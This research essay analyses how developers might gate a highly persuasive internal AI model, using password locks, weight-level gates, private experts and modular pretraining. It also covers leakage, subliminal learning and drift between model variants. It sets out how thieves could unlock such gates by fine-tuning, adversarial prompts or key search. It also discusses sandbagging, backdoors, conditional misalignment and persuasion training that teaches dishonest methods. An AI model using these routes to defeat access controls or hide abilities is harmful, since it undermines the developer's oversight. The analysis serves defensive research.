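Bug explanation was the closest of the 2024 tasks to argument, so it is probably the best guide to how a thief would fare. The thief could easily get demonstrations by asking a rival company's chatbot for persuasive conversations. If the internal persuader is no better than products on sale, a handful of these demonstrations might restore nearly all its strength. If it is much better, the Llama result suggests that weaker demonstrations would recover only part of the difference, and the thief would need reinforcement learning for the rest. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to fail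 as it did in maths, because even a 6-point persuader changes some minds, which gives the training some successes to reward. The thief would still need data on who was persuaded.

### Why a half-open lock is hard to notice

If a locked medical model names a restricted drug dose, that one reply proves the lock has failed. A persuasion model produces an argument whether its lock has partly failed or is working, though the argument is worse when the lock works. *Locket* could count refusals because its locked model refuses, but testers have nothing so simple to count when a locked model imitates a weaker persuader.

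To find out whether a suspicious prompt partly opens the lock, the developer would have to compare people who talked with the model under that prompt with people who talked with the normal locked model. The number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²,

where δ is the extra persuasion in points and σ is how much people's final opinions vary after allowing for their starting views. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With σ at 20 points, a lock that opens halfway (δ = 3.5) takes about 510 people per group. A one-point leak takes about 6,300, and all of that tests a single prompt. Attackers can try thousands.

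Counting factual claims or using AI judges would be cheaper, but both have the weaknesses described earlier. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify models that another had trained to hide abilities. The paper used only tasks with clear correct answers and warns that hidden ability may be harder to detect in open-ended tasks.

Attackers also have trouble telling whether they have unlocked a model's persuasive ability. If the lock is on coding ability, they can run the program and see at once whether a prompt worked, but a model with a persuasion lock gives them a plausible argument either way. This slows down a careful attacker but doesn't stop a careless one from using whatever the model writes.

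### What better passwords would fix

**A long random password** stops people from guessing the exact string. It doesn't stop adversarial prompts that bypass the password, and it stops near misses only if the training covers them. Getting the model to output the password may be hard. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only 1 of 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor was related to the backdoor. Someone who steals the weights has a better chance of finding the password. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered one token of a trigger phrase from the weights without running the model, although extra training could hide it. The thief doesn't need the password to use the stolen copy, but could try it on the live service if the developer had used the same password for several checkpoints.

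**Server-side insertion** is meant to stop people from using a shared password. The server deletes the password from anything a user types and adds it only for authorised staff. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest the deletion step, but a filter that looks for the exact password would miss the variants that worked for Africa and Holmes. An authorised user might also get the model to repeat the password from its prompt. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) lets the service supply a user's role directly, so staff never handle a key.

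Africa and Holmes replaced the password with a new token that has no typed form. They trained the token's internal representation, used it as the trigger, and then removed it from the public model, so only someone who controls the server could put it back. In one Qwen test, typing the English instruction had produced harmful answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% with the new token. For sports and financial advice, none of 21 typed prompts had much effect. But an attacker with the weights could still find prompts that partly restored the behaviour in two of the three models. The method also failed for flattery and harassment, which are probably closer to persuasion than reckless sports advice is. Models with the new token produced more harassment on request than those trained with the English instruction.

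Other recent designs change what the key does. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key at the very start of the prompt selects an adapter. The right key worked in all 253 tests, while an unissued key and the right key with a space before it each failed in all 253. In *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues train the model to write out a permission check before it answers, which leaves the decision to the model. Other keys, like the one El Feghali and colleagues designed, rearrange the model's weights, so the prompt contains no password.

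**Rotating passwords** limits the damage from a leak, but changing a trained-in password means retraining the model. Liu and colleagues list their fixed key as a limitation and warn that leaks could give outsiders control. Developers can avoid routine retraining by keeping one internal password that only the server knows and rotating the staff credentials that make the server insert it. If the internal password leaks, the model has to be retrained, which can also damage the lock. When *Locket* put a password lock on database queries as well as maths in one model, maths accuracy without the password rose from zero to 35%, compared with 40% for the model with no lock.

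None of these measures protects a copy of the weights that has already left the company.

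## Experiments with gates built into the weights

A parameter gate changes the model's computation regardless of any claim of permission in the prompt, so users have no password to guess. Researchers tested three kinds in 2026: a secret rearrangement of the weights, a set of private subnetworks that a server flag switches on, and a limit on how much of each layer a request may use. The experiments locked languages, invented facts, tool use and scientific knowledge, but not persuasion, which differs from each of these in ways that affect the result.

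### A secret arrangement of the weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed what they call a tiered language model, in which a secret key swaps about 5% of the parameters. A few swaps exchange attention heads between layers, and the rest exchange single neurons. Attention heads are the parts that let a model draw on earlier words. The key for the 180-million-parameter model had 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps.

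A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped a random 5% of the open model Qwen-3-8B, its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train the model for both arrangements from the beginning.

Call the swappable weights S and all the others R. In the first stage, the model learns to predict ordinary public text in both arrangements. Let L<sub>pub</sub> be its error in the public arrangement and L<sub>key</sub> its error in the keyed one. Training changes the weights along these gradients, which give the direction that reduces the error fastest:

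For S: ∇<sub>S</sub> L<sub>key</sub>

For R: ½ ∇<sub>R</sub> L<sub>pub</sub> + ½ ∇<sub>R</sub> L<sub>key</sub>

The public arrangement still uses the weights in S, but its training can't adjust them to reduce its errors, so it learns to rely on R. The developer can therefore change S later with little effect on the public model.

In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data through the keyed arrangement, minimising

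L<sub>key</sub>(private data) + β · KL(public model before, public model now).

The KL term measures how much the public arrangement's predictions have changed since the first stage, and β, which was 0.1, sets how heavily that change is penalized.

This separated the two modes well in normal use. The 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement got no better at Spanish. In an instruction-following test judged by another AI model, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public one's fell to about 15%. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and recalled none without it. El Feghali and colleagues also built a model with three keys, in which each higher level includes the abilities of the levels below it. A developer could use levels like these to reserve its strongest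 persuader for a few staff.

### Attacks on the key

In the most important test, El Feghali and colleagues simulated a thief who has the weights and some of the private data. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on 200 of the biographies, then asked it about the other 200. It recalled none of them, even after 100 passes through the data. They contrast this result with password locks, which a little fine-tuning can undo.

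The contrast is weaker than it looks because the biographies are unrelated. No two of the invented people share a profession, hobby or salary, so learning about one doesn't help a model guess facts about another. Two comparison models that had never seen any biographies also scored zero on the held-out half. With skills, however, training on one can improve others. When Greenblatt and colleagues retrained a password-locked model on one area of maths, it regained its ability in the others too, and practice at arguing about taxes would probably help a model argue about immigration. El Feghali and colleagues also didn't run the attack on a password-locked model that knew the biographies, and such a model might also have passed.

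A better test, modeled on the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, would fine-tune the public arrangement on a locked skill and check whether it learned faster than a model that had never had the skill. The instruction-following model would suit this test well. A thief might not even need that faster learning, since the keyed arrangement learned instruction-following within 500 training steps on a public dataset, and the thief could train the public arrangement on the same data. A key protects what private training has stored in the weights, but someone with similar data can teach the skill again.

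This affects the earlier comparison of theft risks, because a tiered model's weights contain the results of the persuasion training in scrambled form, while a separate public checkpoint never had that training. If the scrambled weights make relearning easier, a thief would regain a larger share of full strength (ρ) from the tiered model than from the public checkpoint. No one has measured ρ for either.

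Guessing the key looks much harder. El Feghali and colleagues applied random parts of the correct key, with 100 draws at each size. Recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. A thief therefore can't try one swap at a time and watch recall improve. With k swaps among N possible positions, the number of keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2<sup>k</sup> · k!).

Counting heads and neurons separately and multiplying, the 180-million-parameter model has about 2<sup>48,000</sup> possible keys.

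A clever search wouldn't have to try every arrangement. After the private training, the swappable neurons tended to have smaller weights, and a simple detector used this to pick them out with an F1 score of 54%, where 100% would mean finding every one with no false alarms. The detector didn't identify which neurons swap with each other, but a thief could score each guess by how well the rearranged model predicts ordinary English, since the first stage trained both arrangements to do that. El Feghali and colleagues didn't test such a search, and they offer no mathematical proof of security. Exact facts may also be unusually fragile, so a nearly correct arrangement that can't recall anyone's salary might still produce somewhat better arguments than the public one.

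The key is about 6 kilobytes for the smaller model and is estimated to be under 300 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Its small size makes it easy to guard, because the developer can keep it in very few places. But the key is also even easier to steal than a small adapter, because it would fit in an email. The developer can't revoke the key for copies of the weights that are already outside its control. In the current implementation, the server rewrites the weights in memory when it applies the key, so an intruder who copies them at that moment gets the unlocked model without the key.

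Let q be the chance that someone who steals the weights also gets the key. The expected harm from theft is then

t<sub>g</sub> · [q + (1 − q)ρ].

With the earlier invented values (t<sub>g</sub> = 4%, ρ = 0.8), this is 3.2% if no thief gets the key, 3.6% if half do and 4.0% if all do. So if retraining works that well, even a perfectly safe key lowers the figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

A key also can't make the public arrangement less persuasive than an ordinary model, because it can lock only what private training adds. Both arrangements learn from the same public text in the first stage, so both should pick up whatever persuasiveness that text provides.

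### Private experts behind a server flag

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a gate into a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of this kind of model contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and runs only the few that score highest. Huang and Singh added 16 private experts to each of the last two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They trained only the additions, about 151 million parameters, on examples of using software tools, and checked that the original weights hadn't changed.

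The server sets a trusted flag τ to 1 for authorized requests and 0 for all others. Before the router chooses, the gate adds a mask m to the score z of each expert:

m = 0 for private experts if τ = 1

m = 0 for public experts if τ = 0

m = −∞ in every other case

The router then picks the experts with the highest values of z + m. Suppose a private expert scores 9 and a public one scores 2. For a denied request, the mask changes these to −∞ and 2, so the router can't pick the private expert. A prompt might influence the router's scores, but no finite score can offset a mask of −∞.

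The server also accepts only an actual true-or-false value for the flag, so a missing flag, a misnamed one or the word "true" as text all count as a refusal. Huang and Singh also addressed a less obvious leak. Servers save intermediate results from a conversation to avoid repeating work, and results saved during an authorized conversation could carry private computation into a denied one. Their server labels these results and doesn't reuse them across the two modes.

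Tests of the gate covered 64 scenarios, with users claiming to be administrators, malformed flags, and batches that mixed authorized and denied requests. The scenarios produced 96 events in which the server was supposed to deny access, and the private experts ran in none of them. Counters attached directly to the experts matched the server's logs.

As a statistical sample, 96 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and in the earlier calculation the gate has to fail less than about 0.3% of the time to match separate weights. But unlike a password lock, this gate doesn't rely on what a model has learned. If the server software is correct, no prompt can open it. The remaining risks are stolen staff accounts, software bugs and badly configured servers, and Huang and Singh's guarantee assumes that none of these occurs.

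For comparison, an adapter of almost exactly the same size was trained and put behind a switch meant to turn it off for denied requests. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when the server denied access, or 0.04% as often as when the server allowed it. A developer that has to prove the restricted weights took no part in a reply therefore couldn't rely on this switch. The denied adapter doesn't seem to have leaked much ability, though. On one benchmark it scored 54.7%, the same as the model with its private experts denied.

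The private experts helped on some tasks much more than on others:

| Model and test | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75 tasks from ToolFailBench, a test of common tool-use errors | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, 100 new examples similar to the training data | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen, 160 tasks from CCTU, a test of tool use under complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 100 new examples similar to the training data | 9% | 36% |

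An automatic rule scored the first test, but three AI graders that weren't told which system had produced each answer put the gain at 18.7 points, so the gain is probably real. On CCTU, the private experts solved three tasks that the public ones failed and failed four that the public ones solved. The gate worked throughout, but the ability behind it didn't always transfer to new tasks. The same could happen with persuasion. Experts trained on political conversations might be no better at explaining a flaw in a computer program to a judge, which is the kind of argument debate often requires.

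Huang and Singh note that a denial shows only that the private experts didn't run, and that the frozen public model may still have the ability. This matters more for persuasion than for tool use, because the public model already persuades well. Private experts might add very little if they learn by copying examples, since imitation added very little in the 2025 persuasion experiments. Training them against a reward model seems more promising.

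### Limiting how much of each layer can run

Rank gating comes from *No More, No Less*. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. The method rewrites that matrix as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and the gate keeps only the first g:

W(g) = B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub> + … + B<sub>g</sub>A<sub>g</sub>

Each B is a column of numbers, each A is a row, and g is the rank. The pieces are nested, so a higher rank keeps everything a lower one allows and adds more. Cutting down a finished model this way ruins it, so the researchers fine-tuned the pieces. At every step, they reduced the model's errors both at full rank and at one random lower rank.

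In the original design, a program sets the rank for each request from signals that can include the prompt. A user could then try to write prompts that get a higher rank. Vanagas and colleagues avoid this by tying the rank to the user's identity, so the rank acts as a trusted flag with many possible values.

They gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 84 dials, each with ten levels, which makes 10<sup>84</sup> configurations. One configuration ranks below another if none of its dials is higher and at least one is lower. Many pairs have no such order, but any two configurations have a meet, which takes the lower setting of each dial, and a join, which takes the higher. Mathematicians call an arrangement like this a lattice. Here is an example with two dials:

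| Configuration | First dial | Second dial |
|---|---|---|
| Biology restricted | 3 | 10 |
| Chemistry restricted | 10 | 6 |
| Meet | 3 | 6 |
| Join | 10 | 10 |

A user under both restrictions gets the meet. Two users with a different restriction each can share answers and do at least as well on every subject as the better of the two. The developer should therefore also test the join, which in this example is the unrestricted model. If persuasion is the only restriction, all members of the public have the same setting and gain nothing by sharing answers.

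Combining restrictions can do unexpected damage. Suppose a model favors the right answer to a history question by a margin of 10, and each restriction reduces the margin by 6. With one restriction the margin is 4 and the model still answers correctly, but with two it is −2 and the model gets the question wrong. Vanagas and colleagues found this kind of damage in SmolLM2, another small model. No single restriction lowered its score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but three together lowered it by 17.1. A developer that already restricts biology, chemistry and hacking might therefore find that adding a persuasion restriction does far more harm than tests of that restriction alone would suggest.

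The restrictions were weak. Vanagas and colleagues used half of their test questions to search for good configurations and kept the other half for a single final check. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Points removed, search questions | Points removed, held-out questions | Held-out accuracy, unrestricted → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 65.1% → 61.3% |
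| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 47.8% → 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 41.6% → 42.6% |

On the held-out questions, the effect halved for biology and fell by two-thirds for chemistry. For cybersecurity, the restricted model did slightly better than the full one. The biology restriction also lowered scores on the unrelated subjects by 2.9 points, nearly as much as it lowered them on biology. However, the gates seem to have removed the lost knowledge from the model's internal state rather than just hiding it, at least as far as a simple probe could detect.

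Searching for a persuasion setting would be much harder, because every measurement needs people. The search by Vanagas and colleagues began with 24 dials at four settings each. Detecting a change of 3.5 points takes about 510 people per group, so that first sweep would need about 49,000 participants. A single dial would probably have a much smaller effect, which would take more people to detect. Noisier measurements would also make the search even more likely to pick configurations that only look good by chance.

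Lower ranks may also damage the wrong abilities. In *No More, No Less*, reducing the rank hurt performance on hard problems before easy ones. Writing a fluent paragraph full of factual claims is probably easy for a large model, so a rank low enough to make it less persuasive might first ruin its mathematics and programming.

All the claims by Vanagas and colleagues assume that users have only query access. Someone who steals the file can turn every dial to ten. Even for users with query access, the claims concern average accuracy on a set of test questions, so they don't cover an attacker who keeps looking for a prompt that works. *No More, No Less* acknowledges that suppressed abilities may come back under such prompts or after fine-tuning.

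### Keeping the removable part off public servers

If a developer puts any of these gated models on its public servers, an intruder on those servers has access to the strong persuader in some form. With private experts or adapters, the developer can instead use the hybrid described earlier and keep the private part only on internal servers. The trusted flag then determines which server receives a request.

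| Design | What an intruder finds on a public server | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secret arrangement | The strong persuader in scrambled form | 650 million parameters |
| Private experts on every server | The strong persuader, ready to switch on | 30 billion |
| Rank gating | The strong persuader, ready to switch on | 1.7 billion |
| Private experts on internal servers only | The public model | 30 billion, but on a single system |

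This hybrid has the same exposure as separate weights, t<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>p</sub>·ρ + j·r. The public file has had no persuasion training, because Huang and Singh's method leaves the original weights unchanged. A bug in the gate also matters less, since a public server can't run experts it doesn't have. Likewise, the adapter's 1,225 stray calls would have been impossible on a server without the adapter. But the developer has to accept whatever strength a small addition can provide.

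Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a removable part that could in principle make the public model weaker than an ordinary one. They add small modules to each layer at the start of pre-training, one for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

core(h) + m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h) + …,

where h is the input, each E is a module and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them, half in the main experiment. On general text, a random module sometimes joins in, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, and the developer can delete the module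 before putting the model on a public server.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a subject's module deleted, the model performed about as badly on that subject as one that had never read the material. It also resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well as that model did, whereas a standard unlearning method mostly failed. Adapters trained on top of a base model that had never seen the restricted text did just as well in this test. Unlike the modules, the adapters got worse when several were switched on at once.

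The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. A general model can learn a good deal about a subject from the rest of its training data. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the unrestricted model had after 65% of its training. A model with a module deleted did only slightly worse, at 61%. Persuasion overlaps with other writing at least as much as stories about deadlines do, so a public model without its persuasion module would probably still persuade fairly well.

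The method does cope with missing labels, which could matter for persuasion because no one could label every persuasive passage on the web. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, make a similar point about dangerous material, which is expensive to label and can teach a model dangerous abilities even when only a little slips through. When Roland and colleagues removed half of their labels, the model with its modules deleted performed on restricted subjects like an unrestricted model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering and for adapters. Their explanation is that a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. That should work best for material with a distinctive vocabulary, such as virology, and less well for persuasion, which can be about anything.

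A little evidence suggests that modules can hold behaviours as well as subjects. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, describes a toy experiment in which training put two behaviours, seeking diamonds and seeking ghosts, into separate modules with only 1% oversight. Those behaviours are easy to tell apart, but informing and persuading are harder to separate because the same paragraph of evidence can do both. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a restricted ability from wanted ones when they overlap heavily.

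The researchers also don't know how a developer's usual post-training would affect such a model. This gap is serious for persuasion because post-training may have caused the 3.5-point jump between the two releases of GPT-4o. If post-training makes the core more persuasive, deleting a module afterwards won't undo it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a partner in the research, says it hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

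## Experiments on leakage and drift between variants

A gate can keep the public from using the strong persuasion mode, but training that mode may still affect public conversations. This is leakage within one model. For example, practice at winning debates may make the public mode pushier when someone asks whether to buy a house. Separate weights allow leakage between models. If the internal persuasion model writes maths lessons and the developer trains the public model on them, the public model may pick up the persuasion model's habits. Separate models also drift apart. If the developer updates the public chatbot every month and the persuasion model twice a year, the persuasion model may have to debate a tax introduced after its training ended.

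### Traits trained under a prompt

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that closely resembles a role prompt for debaters. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In a simple test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Without the method, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, so training changes its general behaviour less.

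A developer could do the same with persuasion by training a model on winning arguments under an instruction to debate, hoping that the model argues normally when the instruction is absent.

The instruction has to describe the trait to contain it on its own. The researchers showed this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Describing the bad behaviour in the prompt largely prevented this spread, but a meaningless string of characters did not. A password is also meant to be meaningless, but it can still work if the developer trains on contrasting examples without it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their weak answers. A description such as "you are a persuasive debater" should contain the trait better on its own, but any user can type it.

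### What brings the trait back

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models can pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. The table gives the share of bad answers with and without such a resemblance.

| Training | Model | Usual test | Test with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
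| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer has to look like code |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% when the answer has to look like code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% when the answer has to look like code |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

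The contrast was even sharper with inoculation prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When the instruction was restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better and failed only with close variants of itself, so results from one wording are a poor guide to another.

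Suppose a developer trains a model to win debates under the instruction "You are arguing before a judge". Tests without the instruction might find only ordinary persuasiveness, but a user who writes "my sister is judging our argument about nuclear power" could accidentally trigger the model's full persuasive ability. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the failures better than similarity of wording or meaning, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

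An invented token doesn't reliably contain a trait either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehaviour to a special quarantine token, but English synonyms for the token and prompts that negated it often brought the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes designed a new token that made the trait much harder to elicit with a typed prompt. However, their models leaked about as much as models trained with a plain English instruction when nothing in the prompt asked for the trait.

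### Reducing the leakage

Some training choices reduce leakage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. The share of bad answers was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These were small fine-tuning runs, and a full reinforcement learning run might produce more or less leakage.

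Leakage also depends on the prompts used with harmless training examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared giving those examples the inoculation prompt, one neutral prompt, or a variety of neutral prompts, and found that the variety led to the least leakage on average. For persuasion, the developer would include ordinary conversations under many ordinary system prompts, so that the model learns to argue at full strength only under the debate prompt.

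The most promising alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained an adapter to show only the unwanted trait. They froze it, attached it to the model and trained a second adapter on data containing both wanted and unwanted traits, then discarded the first. As with an inoculation prompt, the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, which reduces the training pressure on the second to learn it.

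The simplest version produced far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. It also worked on a skill the model lacked at the start, writing French in a letter-shifting cipher. The second adapter learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while an inoculation prompt failed to keep the cipher out. This is encouraging because persuasion training might also add skills that no prompt can bring out beforehand. But versions that kept more of the wanted trait also leaked more, and the results across nine set-ups were too uncertain to show how much better adapters were than the best alternative.

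### Leakage of persuasion itself

A small leak of persuasiveness is hard to notice. *Emergent Persuasion* found that training on harmless examples of persuasion led to more persuasion attempts on harmful topics, which shows that the effects of persuasion training can spread. The experiment had no gate, so it doesn't show how much of this spread a gate would stop.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to keep persuasiveness while removing abuse. They trained a Qwen model on 24,000 forum replies that were both persuasive and abusive, under instructions to be abusive. Four of the five instructions reduced abuse in ordinary use, and an AI judge rated the replies slightly more persuasive, though it may simply have preferred politer replies. Africa and Holmes's new token failed in their own test on data from the same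 forum.

If the persuasiveness really did survive, a gate may not fully confine it. An inoculation prompt confines the trait it describes, but other traits in the same data can spread to ordinary use. An instruction to "win the debate" might therefore confine the habit of arguing one side but not the skill of choosing the argument most likely to move a listener.

Persuasion training can also teach dishonest methods, which could leak along with the skill. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded only changes of belief, whether or not the methods were honest, and misaligned behaviour increased substantially. Telling the model which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model and changing the reward improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness. A developer should want those changes in its internal persuader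 anyway, and they would also make any leak less harmful.

### When one model trains another

With separate weights, the public model can be free of persuasion training, but only if its training data is free of persuasive techniques. Developers often use one model to write or grade training data for another. If the internal persuader writes customer-service conversations, the public model will learn whatever persuasive techniques they contain. The developer can check the text for these techniques.

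Subliminal learning is harder to catch. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. The experiment works as follows:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers.
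4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same base model, on the lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says owls.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the 2025 experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument uses a little linear algebra. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and learns to copy those outputs under a squared-error loss takes a first step proportional to J<sup>T</sup>JΔ. The overlap between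 that step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (J<sup>T</sup>JΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models were trained from different base models, their weights don't correspond and the guarantee no longer holds.

Subliminal learning is strongest when two models share a base. That makes it a risk for the arrangement that looked best against theft, in which the developer saves the public checkpoint and trains the persuader from a copy. If the persuader later wrote maths lessons used to train the public model, the public model could pick up some of the persuader's willingness to push people, and no reader would find anything wrong with the lessons.

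How much would pass between variants depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all the weights, the student named cats 3% of the time. With the smallest adapter, it named them 87% of the time. Larger adapters transferred less, but penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values made the transfer strong again, as did more data, provided the examples were new rather than repeated. A large developer may train on far more than 25,800 examples, so the 3% figure may understate the transfer it would see.

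Letting the persuader choose data instead of writing it doesn't remove the risk. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that takes existing pairs of better and worse replies and keeps those for which a biased teacher's system prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the better reply. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the bias, even though the teacher wrote none of the text. A persuader that ranks replies for the public model might influence it in a similar way.

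All these experiments concern simple preferences, mostly for animals. Nobody seems to have tested whether persuasive skill passes between models this way. A tendency to push people is more like a preference, and probably passes more easily than the ability to find a good argument. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits passed to student models only when researchers could also produce them by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. This suggests a simple first check: a developer could extract such a vector from its persuader and see whether adding it to the public model's activations makes that model argue harder.

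### How much a shared base matters

A different base model weakens subliminal learning but doesn't prevent it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models. They trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on lists from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

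| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

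Even the lowest results were well above chance. But the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student had become worse at ordinary language, which a developer would notice.

Whether the student and teacher shared a base model mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, the student writes some text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a smaller comparison copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities for animal words reach the student even when the text contains no animals. Removing those words from the calculation cut the transfer sharply. The method is a form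 of distillation, and with an internal persuader as the teacher it would transfer much more than number lists do. The developer couldn't limit the transfer by removing persuasive words, because there is no list of them.

Text that covers many subjects can also carry a preference from one model family to another. In the experiments that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and filters remove answers that seem to mention what it favours. Later work found that human readers and AI judges could often spot subtle traces in the remaining answers. Persuasion would be even harder to filter out, since a well-organised explanation does not look suspicious.

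Under the safest rule, the persuader neither writes nor chooses training data for the public model. If the developer has to break this rule, it can use a control from these experiments and train a second student on data from the same base model without persuasion training. Any difference in how the two students argue is then probably due to the persuader.

### How two variants drift apart

Separate models also drift apart when the developer updates one and not the other. Suppose the developer makes a public model and a persuader from the same base in January, then updates only the public model. By June, the public model has newer knowledge, fixes for jailbreaks and a different style of answering. The developer meant the two models to differ only in persuasion, but they now differ in these ways too.

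This weakens debate as a check on the public model. If the public model mentions a tax introduced in April, the persuader can't check whether the description is right. It may miss an error, or confidently tell the judge that no such tax exists. A search engine would supply the missing fact, but it wouldn't help the persuader recognise a new kind of mistake that the June update introduced. A critic helps only when it spots errors better than the judge does.

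Updates to the public model also make old test results less useful. A developer might test the persuader on thousands of people and treat the result as an upper limit for the public model, but later updates could bring the public model close to that limit without anyone having trained it to persuade. One routine update made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive. In the earlier invented case, the internal persuader moves opinion by 20 points and a jailbroken public model by 13, and exposure with separate weights is 10.7%. If an update raises the public figure to 16.5 points, r rises from 0.65 to about 0.83. A thief could presumably do at least as well as a jailbreaker, so ρ rises to about the same level and exposure reaches roughly 12.6%. Separate weights then lose most of their advantage over the gated single model's 14%, even though the persuader hasn't changed.

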